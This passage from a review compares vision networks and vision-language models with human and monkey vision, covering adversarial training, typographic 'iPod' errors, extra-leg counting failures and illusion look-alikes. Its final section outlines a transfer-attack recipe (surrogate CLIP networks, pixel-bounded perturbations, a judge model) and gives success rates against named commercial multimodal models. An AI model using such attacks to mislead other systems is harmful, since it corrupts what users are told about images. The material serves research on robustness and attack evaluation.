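There are six pairs of networks and 56 ways to assign two different labels. With three pictures for each combination, that makes 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, so each picture received ten judgments. With no time limit, they chose between the two target labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

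| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 and people, on pictures made to divide it from another network | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L and people, likewise | 50.8% |
| Swin-L and people, likewise | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 and people, likewise | 48.6% |
| The same four networks and people, on pictures made with other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks and people, on all pictures | 67.3% |
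| Pairs of those 17 networks | 67.2% |
| Pairs of people | 81.3% |

The top four figures must average 50%, however human-like the networks are, because the two networks used to make a picture always give opposite answers and every human choice matches exactly one of them. The figures are therefore not evidence that robust networks predict people no better than a coin toss. The average must also be 50% for the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the four networks scored between 45.3% and 54.5%.

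The four scores average 50%, but they did not have to be equal. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the networks, with a realistic amount of variation. That network agreed with the simulated people on 85.5% to 87.9% of the judgments, so the other three would average about 38%. In the real data, no network stood out. Within each pair, people sided with one network between 42.1% and 57.9% of the time, and none of these splits differed reliably from an even one.

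This shows that none of the four networks divides these categories as people do, but not how common their errors are. Four networks with equally rare faults would also tie, because the search looks for the pictures that expose those faults. On a score that took confidence into account, where 1 is a perfect match with people, the two CNNs showed some agreement, but ResNet-101 scored only 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L only 0.15.

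The 17 other networks are better evidence because the researchers had not used them to make or select the pictures. Their individual scores ranged from 60.7% to 73.2% and averaged 67.3%, which is 14 points below the 81.3% agreement between two people. The usual correction for guessing between two options reduces these averages to about 35% and 63%, so the networks reached a little over half the human level. Pairs of people are the fair comparison because the majority opinion of several people predicts one person's choice more accurately than another individual does.

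Even this comparison puts the networks at some disadvantage. Each picture exposes an error in at least one robust network, and other networks with similar training may share that error, but nobody searched for pictures that would expose the quirks of one human participant. The 67.3% figure also does not predict results on ordinary photographs, on which both people and networks are usually right.

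Among the 17 networks, size, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack did not reliably predict agreement with people. Every network in the study had adversarial training, so the study cannot show whether that training improved agreement. The results do show that making a robust network somewhat more robust is unlikely to close the gap.

### Comparison with monkey visual cortex

Qian and colleagues looked for the same kind of agreement in the activity of neurons. They used recordings from two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 images of objects such as cars, boats and faces. The recordings covered 100 neurons in each monkey, from two areas involved in recognising objects, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

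For each pair of categories, the researchers reduced a monkey's or a network's activity to 25 numbers and found the direction that best separated the categories. They recorded how far along this direction each image lay, then correlated two observers' positions for the images within each category. The correlation is high if, for instance, the cars closest to the boats for one observer are also closest for the other. This avoids the problem of unequal accuracy because it uses the ordering of the images instead of counting right and wrong answers. The researchers also corrected for noise in the recordings.

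The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. The correlation between networks and monkeys averaged 0.29 for 43 ordinary ImageNet networks and 0.27 for nine adversarially trained ones. This difference is small, so it is better evidence that adversarial training didn't improve the match than that it worsened it. More accurate ordinary networks tended to match the monkeys less well. Networks trained on larger collections of images averaged 0.24.

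The robust networks were much more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69. Adversarial training seems to have led networks of different designs to order the images in much the same way, but not as the monkeys' neurons did. Robust networks agreed far less on the pictures that Reznik and colleagues made, which is expected because those pictures were chosen to make such networks disagree.

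The figure of 0.57 comes from a single pair of monkeys, and 100 neurons are a tiny sample of either brain. The monkeys were also looking passively at objects that may have meant little to them. Qian and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the result to people. Two systems can react equally weakly to a small change and still disagree about which cars look most like boats, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that single sites in a monkey's cortex are about as sensitive to small perturbations as units in a robust network.

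### What adversarial training makes more human-like

Adversarial training gives a network more of people's tolerance for faint noise, which is all that its objective requires. If an attack can change each of a picture's 150,528 pixel values by at most 4/255, it can move the picture a distance of at most √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the training controls the label only in a small region around each photograph. The objective does not determine where "lion" ends and "race car" begins outside these regions, and the generator's pictures did not have to stay inside them.

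Adversarial training has some benefits beyond resistance to attack, such as more recognisable metamers and perturbations that change what people report seeing. This is probably because a robust network relies less on non-robust features, and so more on features that people can also see. But networks and people can weigh shared features differently, which would explain why they disagree about pictures containing evidence for two categories. Adversarial training has not been shown to give networks the same category boundaries as people, and it did not make them match the monkey recordings more closely.

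A generative goal might do more, because a network that also learns how probable an image is gets some training signal about images far from any photograph. This may be why the network with both goals did best in the experiment by Golan and colleagues. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) extends the idea to ImageNet with 11 networks, whose training ranges from purely discriminative to purely generative, and reports the closest agreement with people between the two extremes.

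## Vision-language models: written labels, altered animals and current systems

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors. But because they learn from text, they can also make mistakes that an ordinary classifier would not. They can name the object that a word in the picture stands for instead of the object shown, or report the number of legs an animal normally has instead of the number in the picture.

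### From picture to answer

A model that answers questions about images usually combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder, often trained like CLIP, turns each tile of the picture into a list of numbers. A small network called a projection converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then produces an answer from the converted picture and the question. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, the encoder produces 1,152 numbers per tile and the projection converts them into 896. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) notes that this can work well even when the language model was trained only on text and its weights are left unchanged.

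Either the encoder or the language model can cause an error. If the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for a dog with four legs and a dog with five, the language model cannot tell them apart. If the numbers differ, the language model may still answer "four" because it learned from a great deal of text that dogs have four legs.

A model's expectation can outweigh the evidence in a picture. Suppose that, before using the picture, the model favours "four" legs over "five" by 1,000 to 1, and the picture favours "five" by 50 to 1. The combined odds still favour "four" by 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Real networks may not combine evidence this neatly, but ordinary training rewards strong expectations because nearly every dog in the training pictures has four legs, even when long grass hides them.

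### A paper label on an apple

When OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each candidate label and choosing the closest match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) investigated why a word can decide this comparison. In one of their examples, a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times scored 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

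OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces the error to units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in several forms. One responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. If the final stages rely mainly on such a unit, they cannot distinguish the object from the written word.

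According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on images and text together. This is plausible because captions often repeat the words on a book cover or shop sign, so a network that learns to read can match more pictures with their captions.

People also read words automatically. In the Stroop effect, which Goh and colleagues cite, people take longer to name the colour of ink when the word spells a different colour, but they usually still name it correctly. Someone looking at the apple also reads "iPod", but treats the word as part of the note. CLIP had to choose one label for the whole picture, as VGG16 did with the toaster sticker. The test would have been fairer if the options had included a label such as "an apple with a note on it".

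The problem has persisted since the original CLIP. *Dyslexify* (2025) proposed a defence and described three test sets, of 1,000, 180 and 110 images, showing objects with misleading notes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) included the largest set in an audit of vision-language models. In November 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* used all three to test another defence.

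CLIP encoders can also cause the same error in models built around them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) altered the parts of the encoder that respond most to written words. Several vision-language models were then much more accurate at answering questions about pictures with misleading text. This kind of experiment needs access to a model's weights, so it doesn't show how often closed commercial models make the same mistake.

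### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures of familiar things with an unfamiliar detail. They had an image generator draw common animals and then add a leg to each. After people rejected the unclear pictures, 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals remained. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

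The five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all scored 100% on questions about 66 unaltered pictures. The table gives their average results on the main test, where the "expected answer" is the one that would be right for the familiar version.

| Subject | Correct | Gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
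| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The overall average was 17.05%, but this includes the yes-or-no questions about illusions, where guessing gives 50%. For the other six subjects, the average was 11.4%.

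The expectation need not come from training. Vo and colleagues invented the grids for the test. The number of marks per cell rose steadily towards the centre, except in one cell that they had changed. When the models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56% of their answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

People make the same kind of mistake when they have very little time. In an experiment with 78 volunteers, those who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds counted its legs correctly 50% of the time and gave the normal number 34% of the time. With two seconds to look, they were right 94% of the time and gave the normal number 5% of the time. The models did far worse than people did at 0.2 seconds, even though they had the whole picture available throughout.

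### Telling the model to look again

Asking the models to double-check their answers raised their average accuracy only from 17.05% to 19.75%. Telling them beforehand to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised it to 18.92%. Telling models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

Analyzing the image further helped more than these instructions did. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging images, but it used them on only about 30% of questions, scoring 51.6% on those compared with 25.1% overall. Some of the difference may come from which questions o4-mini used the tools on. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model trained to mark the position of each item, counted the legs correctly 74.4% of the time, so the extra legs were visible enough for a model to find.

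Adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-4.1 more than o4-mini. With one normal and one five-legged animal, both correctly labeled, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its responses sometimes disputed the labels. A further hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised GPT-4.1 to 60.8%, but this hint gives away part of the answer by ruling out the normal number. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) also concludes that examples can help.

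### Encoding or expectation?

To find out where the error arises, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal activity of LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time using the encoder's output and 89.1% using the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

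This is good evidence that the encoder's output differs between the two kinds of picture, but the difference may not come from the extra leg. The image generator made the five-legged animals by editing finished pictures. If the four-legged ones were not edited, the classifier could have learned to detect traces of editing instead. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* avoids this problem by passing the normal pictures through the same generator as the altered ones. The complete model was also poor at counting in general, scoring only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer.

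In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) separately altered some of the weights in the encoder and the language model of Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model. One change made the encoder's first step process the picture in finer detail. The other made the language model more likely to count what the picture shows instead of giving the usual number. The table shows how many runs were correct for two altered pictures, an Audi logo with five rings instead of four and a wolf with an extra leg.

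| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Five-ring logo | Wolf with an extra leg |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Finer view only | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Counting change only | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Both | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The model misread the wolf because its view lacked detail, and the logo because it relied too much on expectation. In its written reasoning about the logo, the unchanged model named the brand first and then counted to four. The finer view gave the language model four times as much data about the logo but made no difference. Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures because their changes to the model corrected the answers, so the table cannot show how common each cause is, only that both exist in the same model.

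### Scores in 2026

Two other tests from 2026 used new pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compared answers about original and altered images. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. The table combines their counting results with scores on the test by Vo and colleagues.

| Published | Test | Model | Correct on altered pictures |
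|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vo and colleagues, full set | GPT-5 | 30.7% |
| July 2026 | *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 15.1% |
| July 2026 | *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.5% |
| August 2026 | Lan and colleagues | Claude 4.6 | 17% |
| August 2026 | Lan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 20% |
| August 2026 | Lan and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 | 26% |
| November 2026 | Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | GPT-6 Luna | 50.8% |
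| November 2026 | Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.8% |
| November 2026 | Vo and colleagues, 128 questions | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.7% |

GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures in the July test, so a general inability to count does not explain its 15.1% score. Lan and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash had answered wrongly, so the August scores are a poor measure of how often the models fail.

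Zhang and colleagues' November scores are much higher than those of 2025. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the smaller sample may contain a different mix of subjects, but a rise from 17% to between 51% and 75% is too large to dismiss. Qwen3.8-27B reached 91.1% with both changes, although Zhang and colleagues had developed them partly on other questions from the same test.

Models still make this error, though. Zhang and colleagues also gave the five-ring logo and the wolf to Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra at various settings. The four models were right about the logo in 9 of 21 runs and about the wolf in 3 of 21. None of them is its maker's strongest model, so Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra might do better.

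### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) includes a version in which one line really is much longer. A model that recognises the famous figure may describe the lines as equal, although people can easily see the difference.

Ullman made look-alikes of this kind for ten illusions, along with simpler control pictures, and showed them to eight models. An answer counted as human-like if it described a look-alike or control accurately. For a real illusion, either giving the illusory answer or calling the picture an illusion counted. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision, recognised the real illusions but also called most of the look-alikes illusions, and that rose to all or nearly all when the question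 began "In the following visual illusion". They also called some of the control pictures illusions.

Ullman did not test people, because the look-alikes were meant to be obvious. A person who knows the originals might also say "I know this one" at first glance, but would notice the real difference when they looked again. The study used only ten look-alikes, so it shows that the error exists but does not measure precisely how often it occurs.

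Vo and colleagues found the same problem in 2025 with altered versions of six illusions. GPT-4.1 was right about 92.2% of the originals but only 5.1% of the altered versions, as one would expect if it nearly always gave the textbook answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better on the altered versions (65.9%) than on the originals (42.7%), so not every model relied on the textbook answer to the same extent.

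Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026, with and without written reasoning before the answer. The test used new drawings of 25 illusions, each with a reversed version, in which the misleading elements favoured the opposite answer or took another form, and a control without those elements.

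Illusory answers were much less common when the question was which line "is actually longer". Sonnet gave them less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave them 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. Sonnet also identified real differences of 10% in the control pictures at least 99% of the time. These pictures were easier than Ullman's look-alikes because they lacked the misleading elements.

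The illusory answers returned when the question was which line "looks" longer, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. To check that the models were not simply preferring one position, Watanabe calculated

D = answers naming the illusion's side ÷ all answers naming either side

A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, because the reversed drawing moves the illusion to the other side. After reading the true answer, Sonnet with reasoning averaged 0.85, so its answers depended on the drawing and not only on the name of the illusion.

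People also continue to see an illusion after learning the truth, but the model may have learned how people describe such drawings. Watanabe's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The match with people was also uneven, as Sonnet followed the Müller-Lyer illusion every time it named a side but showed no consistent direction for the Ponzo illusion. Watanabe tested no people on these drawings, some of which may produce only a weak illusion.

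Sonnet and Haiku still reported some illusions that were not there. In at least 94% of answers, they described control versions of two patterns famous for apparent motion as moving or shimmering. In at least 90%, they reported a triangle in a control version of the Kanizsa figure, whose notched discs had been turned outwards so that they no longer suggested a triangle. In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and usual answer before the models replied. The models could therefore still be recognising a famous figure instead of inspecting the picture, as Ullman had suggested.

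### Small perturbations and commercial models

Attackers cannot calculate gradients through a commercial model whose weights are secret, but they can make a perturbation on open networks and hope that it transfers. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) sets out a common test:

1. Pair a photograph with an unrelated target photograph.
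2. Alter the first photograph over 300 steps so that three CLIP networks encode it more like the target, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255.
3. Ask the commercial model to describe the altered photograph and the target separately.
4. Have another model, GPT-4o, rate the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, and count a score above 0.5 as a success.

These attacks still work on fairly recent models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each tested with 1,000 image pairs.

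An attack could pass this test even if the model partly recognised the original object, because a description that mixes the two pictures could count as a success. In May 2026, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.8. Its attack succeeded on 17.7% of pictures for GPT-5.4, 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 and 30.7% for Claude 4.7. The threshold may not explain the whole gap between the two studies, because the models and attacks also differed.

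*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Unlike counting four rings on a five-ringed Audi logo, this error cannot come from what the models expect of the object, because pizza has no association with elephants. The perturbation must have changed how the models encoded the picture. It was made using open networks and also worked on these commercial models, which suggests that they rely on some of the same faint features as CLIP.

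Judging by the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, people are much less sensitive to changes of this size, although those experiments used perturbations from different networks and with different targets.

The success rates also depend on the attack. In the October comparison, the best earlier method succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.0% of pictures, and the new method succeeded on 55.7%. A low rate for a newer model could therefore mean that it resists perturbations better or that nobody has yet found an attack that works well against it.
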